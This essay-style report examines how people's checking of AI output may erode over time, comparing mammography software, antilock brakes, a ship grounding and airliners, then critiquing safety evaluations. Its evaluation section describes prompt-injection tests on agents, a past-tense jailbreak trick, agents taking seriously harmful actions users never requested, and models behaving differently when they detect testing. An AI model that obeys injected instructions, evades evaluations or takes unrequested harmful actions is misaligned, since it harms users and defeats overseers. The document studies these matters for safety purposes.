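No earlier technology will match on every question, so the managers should also write down how each mismatch could mislead them. For example, an airline pilot has a co-pilot who watches the same instruments. If the hospital's doctors work alone, evidence from airlines may make the managers too optimistic.

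### Why memorable failures mislead

Suppose a hundred ships lose their satellite signal in a year. On 95 of them, the officers notice within an hour and navigate by other means. The other five run aground, and investigators write a report on each, all about officers who failed to check. Someone who read only those reports would think that officers never notice a lost signal.

Mammography software, antilock brakes, ship navigation and airliners are well documented, but people studied them partly because something surprising or terrible happened. These cases can show how early evidence goes wrong, but not how often it does. Choosing famous successes causes the opposite error. A fairer list would come from a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every device that a regulator approved in a given year to help doctors read scans.

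### Software that marks possible cancers

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so a radiologist will look at them again. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms.

In an early test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. Screening had cleared all of them, but 31 later turned out to have cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings of those 31 women without the detection software and 42.1% with it. False alarms also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9% of readings of healthy women. The software brought 58 more correct detections and 118 more false alarms, or about two extra false alarms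 for each extra detection.

That might be a good trade when a quarter of the women have cancer, as in the test, but cancer is much rarer in routine screening. At 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002, doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of only about 55 in every 10,000 screening mammograms. If radiologists there had responded to the software as the 19 did, they would have found about five more cancers per 10,000 mammograms and raised nearly 700 more false alarms, or about 130 for each extra cancer.

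Fenton, Taplin and colleagues studied those 43 facilities in 2007. Seven introduced the software during the study. After they did, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same.

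Even this study may have been too early to show mature use. A later analysis, which NEJM Clinician also summarises, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which had used the software for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, or the first seven facilities may have been unusual. But sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists found, still didn't improve.

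*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined about 625,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The researchers told HealthDay that radiologists should have known the detection software well by then (*Computer-Aided Mammograms May Not Be Worth the Cost*, 2015). The software did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Among radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, the odds of finding a cancer were 47% lower with it. At those odds, a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers without the software would find about 83% with it.

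One possible reason is that radiologists treated unmarked areas as safe. In the early test, the software had marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cases, so a radiologist who looked only at the marks would have missed nearly half. But Lehman and colleagues didn't assign the software at random, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 3% to 71%, so the evidence that the software did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

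The radiologists in the early test knew it was a test, and they read only cases that screening had already cleared. Both conditions could have made the software look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. These results also concern the software of that period, and newer systems may help more.

### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

When a driver brakes hard, the wheels can lock, and the car slides without responding to the steering wheel. Antilock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe tests that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ran between 1988 and 1991. In 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel antilock brakes, no vehicle turned sideways. On wet asphalt or concrete, the brakes typically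 shortened stopping distances by 14%.

But in crash records from 1989 to 1993, cars with antilock brakes had 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. They had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, so the overall effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew to press the antilock brake pedal firmly and steer gently. Ordinary drivers might let go when the pedal vibrated, or pump it as they had learned to with older brakes. From 1995, regulators and manufacturers taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 then found smaller increases in run-off-road crashes, and these increases were no longer statistically significant. Many safety experts concluded that the problem had been temporary.

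That conclusion was premature, because the studies used only two or three years of crashes and could easily have missed a modest effect. With data from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang found a 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars (90% confidence interval 3% to 15%). The increase was 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. The effect on all fatal crashes was still close to zero, but antilock brakes reduced crashes of all severities combined by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans. The brakes were therefore less effective than the track tests had suggested, though safer than they had appeared in the first crash records.

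Kahane and Dang couldn't explain the remaining increase. They suggest that some drivers still don't know how to use the brakes, or get little practice because the brakes seldom activate. The increase was similar in older and newer cars, so faults in the early designs are a less likely explanation.

Some researchers think drivers with antilock brakes or airbags took more risks because they felt safer. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get these features, but neither feature had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues infer that drivers gave up some of the extra safety for faster trips.

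However, they didn't measure how fast anyone drove, and drivers who misused the brakes could have produced the same result. Only 32 of the accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so they could have missed a real benefit.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of cars on Ohio roads with a laser speed gun and used number plates to find out which ones had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the difference wasn't significant. A later NHTSA study of everyday driving also found that people with antilock brakes didn't drive faster, accelerate faster or press the brake harder.

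In an earlier closed-course experiment, drivers did go faster with antilock brakes, but only after the researchers had explained the benefits and let them practise. In a national survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, many drivers didn't know what antilock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them, so they could hardly have taken more risks because of the brakes.

Professional drivers may be different. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, so careful drivers couldn't choose the safer car. The study identified six ways in which drivers offset the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer. The roadside evidence counts against the claim that ordinary drivers sped up, but they could still have become less attentive, which a speed gun wouldn't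 detect.

AI researchers face the same difficulty when a better product fails to improve results. Users may have become less careful, or they may never have learned to use the product properly. The results alone can't show which, so a firm might train users who only need reminders, or the reverse.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

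The early evidence in this case was the crew's own experience with satellite navigation (GPS), which had worked well for them for about three years. The navigator found all the equipment in perfect order before the ship left Bermuda. The cable to the GPS antenna came loose within about an hour and a half of departure, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for drift. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off course, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours.

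The receiver had chirped for one second and then displayed two small abbreviations, but it was in the chart room, away from the main console. It also sent the autopilot a signal that its data were invalid. The manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that signal, because its engineers expected a failed GPS to send no position at all.

The ship seemed to have several other checks on its position. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate, but after the failure both used the same speed and heading, so they agreed. Officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, using coordinates from the GPS. The captain looked at the chart and the radar map, which showed that same position. These checks all relied on the failed receiver or the same speed and heading data, so none could verify the position independently. A separate radio navigation system had the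 right position, but the officers didn't compare it with the GPS carefully enough to notice the difference.

Experience with earlier failures may have made things worse. When the GPS had lost its signal before, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so officers could reasonably have learned that a GPS failure was easy to notice. A few months before the accident, the company moved the antenna to reduce these interruptions, and the crew complained about them much less. When an AI system's most obvious errors disappear, its users may similarly expect any remaining errors to be obvious.

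Time on the ship doesn't explain the accident well, because a long-serving officer and a newcomer both trusted the display over other evidence. The chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship, identified a buoy by radar without confirming it by eye, and it was probably the wrong one. The second officer had joined less than six weeks earlier. He failed to find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, and he took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights and, later, discoloured water ahead.

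The accident shows how an error can get past several people, but not how often it does. The NTSB doesn't estimate how many other crews lost their GPS signal and noticed. The case is also unusual because the second officer's false report deprived the captain of a warning he had asked for.

### Airliners and the strongest reply to pessimism

The NTSB compares the grounding with several airline accidents between 1972 and 1985 in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position, and the plane crashed. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position themselves.

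The risk of dying on a commercial flight kept falling as automation spread and is now a small fraction of what it was in the 1970s, although someone who read those reports at the time might have expected more crashes. Pilots still depend heavily on automation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble.

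Training, incident reporting and certification help to explain why flying became safer anyway. Airline pilots regularly return to simulators to practise handling failures they may never meet in the air. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, so investigators can learn from errors somebody caught as well as from crashes. Regulators must approve an airliner's design, and any major changes to it, before it carries passengers. Engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings improved over the same decades, so we can't say how much each factor contributed.

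The strongest reply to pessimism about AI is that users may check its work less because institutions do more of the checking. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, and they would be less safe if they had to. By this argument, if a study finds that people check AI less, that may be the start of a sensible division of labour, in which engineers, inspectors and standards bodies take over work that users never did well.

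In cars, for example, antilock brakes increased fatal run-off-road crashes despite years of advice to drivers. Electronic stability control, which Mercedes-Benz first offered in 1997, doesn't depend on advice because it automatically brakes individual wheels when a car starts to lose control. Kahane and Dang cite an early estimate that it reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars that already had antilock brakes. Together, the two systems would reduce them by about 30% (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). The United States required stability control on all new cars from September 2011, so it also protects drivers who have never heard of it.

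But several checks protect people only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose users of an AI system catch 80% of its errors, so 20% get through. Later, users catch only 10%, but an automatic test catches 70% and a reviewer catches 60%. If the three work independently, about 11% of errors get through (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4), fewer than before. If the reviewer catches only errors that the test would also catch, 27% get through (0.9 × 0.3), more than before. The checks on the Royal Majesty failed because they overlapped in this way.

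Institutions also need to hear about errors that users caught or that did no harm, and someone must have the power to demand a repair. After the grounding, the NTSB sent recommendations to nine organisations, including the ship's owner, both equipment manufacturers and the bodies that set standards for marine electronics. By the time its report came out, the autopilot's manufacturer had already begun to change how its systems read GPS data. Before the accident, standards for the design of such bridges were optional, and no international rule required formal training on the system.

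Approval must also keep up with changes to the product. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Regulators had certified the aircraft even though new flight-control software could act on a single faulty sensor, so pilots and passengers were relying on a check that hadn't worked. After the crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing changed the software, which shows that they could at least stop people from using a dangerous product.

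These conditions hold for some uses of AI. Many software teams run automatic tests and have a colleague review each change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. AI companies can also fix a fault for all their users overnight, much faster than an airline can modify its planes. But they can change a product just as quickly, before any outsider has examined it, so an inspector who spends a year certifying a chatbot might approve a version that is no longer in use.

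Elsewhere, the conditions mostly don't hold yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no third-party testing for Perplexity's browser agent. Some laws require developers to report the most serious incidents, but if a nurse notices that an AI summary left out an allergy, the error usually won't be reported outside the ward. Answers to personal questions usually have no reviewer. If people in these situations check less, nobody else is likely to make up for it.

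### How well each case matches AI

The table shows whether each earlier technology resembles today's chatbots, agents, both or neither on the five questions.

| Question | Mammography software | Antilock brakes | Royal Majesty's navigation | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users see errors? | Both: a missed cancer looks like a clear image | Neither: drivers feel a skid | Both: the wrong position looked normal | Agents, where tests expose errors |
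| How soon do users find out? | Both: often months later | Neither: within seconds | Both: the crew found out too late | Neither: usually during the flight |
| Who bears the loss? | Both, at work: mainly the patient | Chatbots, in private life: often the driver | Neither: the crew shared the danger | Neither: pilots share the danger |
| How often does the product change? | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
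| Who else checks? | Chatbots: often nobody rechecks a cleared image | Chatbots: nobody, in an emergency | Agents, where reviewers rely on the agent's own account | Agents, in well-run software teams |

None of the four products changed as often as AI does, so they can't show whether people will keep learning where a system fails when a new version arrives every few months. Cars with partial driving automation are a slightly closer comparison because they can receive software updates.

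Mammography software is the best match for AI that professionals use on someone else's behalf. A tool can help people find more errors in a test full of them without helping in routine work, where errors are rare. This applies to AI as well, because its errors are also often rare and hard to see. The finding that mammography software gave no benefit doesn't apply to AI, because that result depended on how good the software was.

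Antilock brakes are a poor comparison for AI, but they still give a reason to doubt tests in which experts stand in for ordinary users. The fall in excess run-off-road crashes from 28% to 9% is a weaker guide to AI, because drivers could learn from public campaigns and from feeling the pedal vibrate, whereas many AI users never find out that they made a mistake.

The Royal Majesty accident's lesson about shared sources doesn't depend on how similar ships are to AI. If a manager checks an agent's work by reading the agent's summary, a second manager who reads the same summary adds little. But we can't estimate from the accident what share of managers will check work this way.

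Air travel has become safer while depending more on automation, so evidence that users check AI output less doesn't by itself show that harm will increase. AI may not follow the same path, however, because most AI products lack the training, reporting and certification that airlines have.

For the hospital, mammography is therefore the better starting point, and the airline manager's argument applies only if the hospital builds similar protections. It could have pharmacists consult the original record, collect reports of omissions that staff catch, and repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the system. If it does none of these, its patients will depend on each doctor continuing to open the record.

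## Judge which safety evaluations depend on user behaviour

A hospital that repeats its tests whenever the supplier changes the system could still miss a change in how its own doctors use it. If doctors start opening the original records less often, some of the old results will be out of date even though the software is the same. The results most likely to be out of date are from the tests that relied most on what people did.

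Safety evaluations test whether an AI system could cause harm or whether a safeguard works. The table sorts them by their assumptions about users.

| Evaluation | Assumption about users | How mature use could change it | Likely error in the early result | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the model alone | They will make requests, and give the system access, much as in the test | They delegate more and find new ways to phrase requests | Too reassuring about risk in use | Good for growing delegation, thin on access |
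| Trial with human participants | They will be about as skilled and trusting as the participants | They get better at using AI, or trust it more | Too reassuring about misuse, either way for wrong advice | Weak |
| Monitoring of real use | They will resemble current users | Different people arrive and defaults change | Either way | Good that users change, weak on the effect |
| Safeguard that needs a person to notice | They will keep paying attention | Prompts become routine and errors rarer, or users gain skill | Probably too reassuring | Good over minutes and weeks, poor over years |

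### Tests of the model alone

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks in July 2026. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in Claude Code's automated approval mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a similar mode of Codex, was 5.83%.

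This test didn't depend on anyone noticing anything, so its result can't go out of date because users have become careless. The result is less precise than one from 720 different scenarios would be, because repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. Even if 4% of all possible scenarios worked, a random sample of 72 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

The risk to a user can change even if the test result stays correct. If an attack succeeds once in every 1,000 times an agent meets one, and one web page in 500 contains an attack, an agent that reads ten pages a week will meet about one attack a year. Its user can expect a successful attack about once every thousand years. Two years later, the model is just as resistant, but her agent reads 1,000 pages a week, so she can expect a successful attack about once a decade. It could also cost her much more,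 because she has since connected the agent to her bank account.

She could also reduce the risk, for example by giving the agent a separate account with little money. The growth in long Codex tasks suggests that people hand over more work as agents mature, but there is much less evidence about what they let agents access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evaluators should assess the configured system and its operating conditions, because a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions used in deployment.

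The results of tests on the model alone also depend on how requests are phrased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. If tricks like this spread among users, a refusal rate measured with plainly worded requests will overstate how often the model refuses in practice.

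### Trials with human participants

Language models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help novices make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

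Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest benefit remains plausible.

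The result applies to later novices only if they are about as good at getting help from AI as these participants, who had four hours of training and up to eight weeks of practice. Hong and colleagues expect this skill to change as people become more familiar with AI, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. If novices improve, the trial understates the later risk.

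There is little direct evidence that practice would make much difference. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Previous experience with AI didn't clearly change how much the models helped either. But both analyses were too small to rule out a useful effect, and everyone had received the same training. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

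Changes in the models may matter more than changes in the novices. The trial used models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed. But the researchers used versions without the safety filters that companies add to public products, so the trial may overstate how much help an ordinary customer could have got at the time.

Biology novices can also have experience with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for computer-based tasks, and some of them had experience writing prompts and evaluating models. Those participants may resemble the novices of a few years from now more closely than people new to both biology and AI would.

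Trials that test whether people accept wrong advice are harder to extrapolate. In the experiment where a chatbot gave 199 people three wrong answers out of six, some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. With practice, people like these might learn which answers to doubt, or they might stop doubting them at all. Nobody has followed such a group for long enough to find out.

### Monitoring of real use

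Monitoring avoids the artificial conditions of a trial, but it covers only the people using the product at the time. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in automated mode.

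These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would have contained serious harm, so automated mode would look slightly worse.

The 2.4% also depends on who was using automated mode. In May and June, people generally had to choose it, but since August it has been the default for new sessions on several plans. The figure may be too low for everyone who now gets the mode automatically if the first people to choose it were unusually skilled at giving instructions, or too high if they had the most ambitious tasks. We have good evidence that the users of AI products change, but none on which of these errors is larger here. Anthropic can at least repeat the analysis with the new users, which is harder to do with an eight-week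 laboratory trial.

### Safeguards that need someone to notice

Manual approval is a safeguard only if people refuse dangerous requests. To find out whether they do, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error) instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

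Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had caught the same share of those 116 commands as they did of the other 937, they would have caught about 17.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, or what Anthropic calls approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start. A decline within a session also doesn't show how the catch rate changes over a year.

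The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the approval prompts. If manual approval catches 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other three-quarters and none in these, it catches about 10% overall.

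Even in automated mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly attempted things that looked risky, so the user's answer matters more than usual. A user who hasn't seen a prompt for weeks may pay more attention to it, as people did after a break from security warnings. She may also have lost track of what the agent is doing. Anthropic's experiment tested people who saw prompts constantly, so we can't tell from it which effect would be stronger.

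### How much better must the system become?

Suppose an AI system makes a harmful mistake in 3% of its outputs and people catch 80% of those mistakes. Six outputs in every 1,000 then cause harm. If people catch only 40%, the share they miss triples from 20% to 60%, and 18 outputs in every 1,000 cause harm. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep harm per use at its original level.

In general, harm per use stays level when

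new error rate ÷ old error rate = (1 − old catch rate) ÷ (1 − new catch rate)

The error rate would have to fall further if people used the system more or if its mistakes became more serious. If use quadrupled, for example, the rate would have to fall to a twelfth of its old level, or 0.25%, to keep total harm the same.

A developer who tested only the model could easily conclude that harm had fallen when it had risen. Suppose a new version lowers the error rate from 3% to 1.5%. The developer could truthfully report that the model is twice as reliable. But if the share of errors that users catch has meanwhile fallen from 80% to 40%, the number of outputs that cause harm rises from six to nine in 1,000.

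As with the insurer's letters, a decline in checking does the most harm where people used to check well. Anthropic's testers went from rejecting 17% of dangerous commands to rejecting 5%. A 13% reduction in the number of dangerous commands would offset that decline, because testers were already approving most of them.

### What official reports say about the gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and how they perform in the real world. Many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, and good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Testers also can't anticipate every way a system might fail.

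Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues conclude that understanding risk requires looking at real deployments, including how different users interact with a system.

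Much of this gap would exist on the first day of release, before any user had formed a habit. For example, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, and following users over time wouldn't solve that problem. But even a perfectly realistic test on release day wouldn't show whether people will still be checking the system's work two years later.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing change over time. It reports on three workshops that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. Participants asked how to document the ways users change their behaviour as they use AI. One said the feedback loop between people and AI systems was something "we're not thinking about enough".

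Relations between people and AI systems took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. Rao and colleagues say this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. They also note that tracking a system over a long period takes extra work, and that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The report, published in March 2026, doesn't tell companies how to solve these practical problems, although participants repeatedly asked for such guidance.

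### What the EU's AI Act assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these overseers must be able to monitor the system and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

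These requirements concern what the design makes possible. A hospital's system could give doctors everything they need to check a summary, and most might still stop checking after a year. Awareness may not prevent this, since participants in the 1992 flight simulation missed failures despite a warning that the software was imperfect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The hospital, for instance, decides how many patients a doctor must see in an hour.

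The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by matching faces on camera footage against a watch list. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 80% of false matches and they work independently, 4% get past both. If each later catches only 40%, then 36% get past both, nine times as many. The rule protects people even less if the second person gets used to agreeing with the first.

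Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk requirements. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff, so employers who previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy must now support its development.

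Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The data could reveal a decline in oversight, but not if the provider records only how often people approve the system's outputs.

White & Case says the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. On that reading, Article 72 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. How much providers must already do is less clear, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. That is three months before the first postponed requirements take effect, so there is still time to include a measure of how well people catch errors.

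### Do evaluations claim to predict anything?

Evaluators can reply that they only describe present systems. A test report gives the date, model and conditions, and it may be entirely accurate about them. Hong and colleagues, for example, put "Mid-2025" in their title, so they are hardly to blame if someone applies their result to novices in 2028.

This is a fair defence of the evaluators, but it doesn't cover everyone who uses their results. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models. A release decision affects everyone who uses the model until the company withdraws it, including people who first try AI after its release. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

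In 2025, several companies allowed for this uncertainty by releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Unlike a company that left out the safeguards because a trial found no benefit to novices, they didn't have to assume that later novices would be no more skilled than the ones they knew about.

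Anthropic used its own tests to justify a lasting change. The tests compared automated mode with how a typical user handled permission prompts, and Anthropic made that mode the default in August. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow, although its published data came only from Claude Code. People who use the other apps for email or travel bookings may differ from programmers in what they ask for and what they notice.

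The comparison behind that decision should hold up fairly well as use matures. If people pay even less attention to prompts, manual approval gets worse and the case for automated mode gets stronger. But Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, which depends on a skill they will practise less under the new default.

Whether a company can reverse its decision also matters. Anthropic could restore the old default with an update if monitoring showed that the new one was causing harm, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't recall the copies. So a trial in which this year's novices gain little from a model is a weaker reason to publish its weights than to offer it through a website, where the company can add restrictions as users become more skilled.

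## Design studies that follow use as it matures

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise referral letters from family doctors. Hospital doctors read the summaries to decide which patients need an urgent appointment, and they can open the original letter with one click. In the first month, they catch most of the summaries that leave out a warning sign. To find out whether they still do so two years later, the hospital has to keep testing the doctors, and it can collect some of the data it needs only at the start.

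### Six steps, in order

Before collecting any data, the hospital should write down which behaviour and which harm it is studying. Otherwise it could later pick whichever record looks best, such as how often doctors open the original letter. Here the behaviour is correcting a summary that omits a warning sign, and the harm is an urgent patient waiting for months in the routine queue. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial checking tasks.

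The second step is to recruit from a list of every doctor who will have to use the system, including those who would rather not. Studies that advertise for participants tend to get enthusiasts. Hümmer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, classes and lab activities, and think their volunteers probably knew more about AI than average and had less to lose from a mistake than clinicians do. Doctors who avoid the system until the hospital requires it should join the study on the day they start using it. Researchers can then compare their first months of use with the volunteers'.

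Third, the hospital tests the same doctors repeatedly, for example after a week and then after one, three, six, 12 and 24 months. The early tests are close together because habits can form within hours, as they did among people who borrowed partly automated cars. But repeated testing can change people. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), based on interviews with museum staff about AI over several years, warns that the annual interviews may have led staff to pay more attention to AI or to rehearse a story of personal growth. To check for this, the hospital could wait a year before first testing some doctors. If they do as well as the doctors tested all along, the testing probably made little difference.

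The fourth step is to keep a dated log of every change to the model, the screen, the default settings and the hospital's own rules. The hospital can also run the same few hundred old letters through each new version to see whether that version makes fewer errors or different ones. When the hospital expects a large update, it can test a random half of the doctors the week before and the other half the week after, which separates the update's immediate effect from slower changes in habit.

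The fifth step is to measure the catch rate, which requires errors the researchers already know about.

Finally, the hospital should report who dropped out, and whether they left the study or stopped using the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Because these people still answered, the researchers could count their use as zero. They also repeated the analysis without them and got consistent results. The researchers know much less about the 743 people who didn't answer. They corrected for their absence statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

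Researchers can also compare people who stayed with people who left. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) did this for a pilot at a state transport department. It found no significant differences in starting scores for trust or perceived usefulness, and concluded that dropout was largely random. This comparison is useful, but starting scores don't reflect what happens afterwards. For example, an employee might have left because she lost all trust in the system after one bad answer. Asking people who leave a short question about why would help researchers identify such cases.

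Even a few departures can skew a study's findings. The museum panel shrank only from 23 people to 19, but it lost both of its collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. The study acknowledges that their departure may have made resistance seem to fade.

### Planting known errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Clinical laboratories in the United States must similarly process samples without first seeing their known results,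 according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

The hospital could collect omissions that the AI system has actually made, then write referral letters for fictional patients and recreate the same kinds of omission in their summaries. The share of errors that doctors catch can depend heavily on which kinds are included. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, planted eight defects in a data analysis and asked 20 professionals to criticise it. Fourteen noticed that the analysis had left out the people needed for a comparison, but only five objected to an arbitrary cut-off and a causal claim based on a correlation. If the first test used defects like the missing comparison group and the second used defects like the other two, the catch rate would fall from 70% to 25% even if the doctors had not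 changed. The hospital should therefore prepare several sets of errors and randomly assign which doctor sees which set in each wave.

Next, a few doctors outside the study try to tell the fictional cases from real ones, and the hospital discards any fictional ones they identify. At airports, 51 officers rated 600 of the projected images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying where no one would hide it. An officer who learns to spot such images could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

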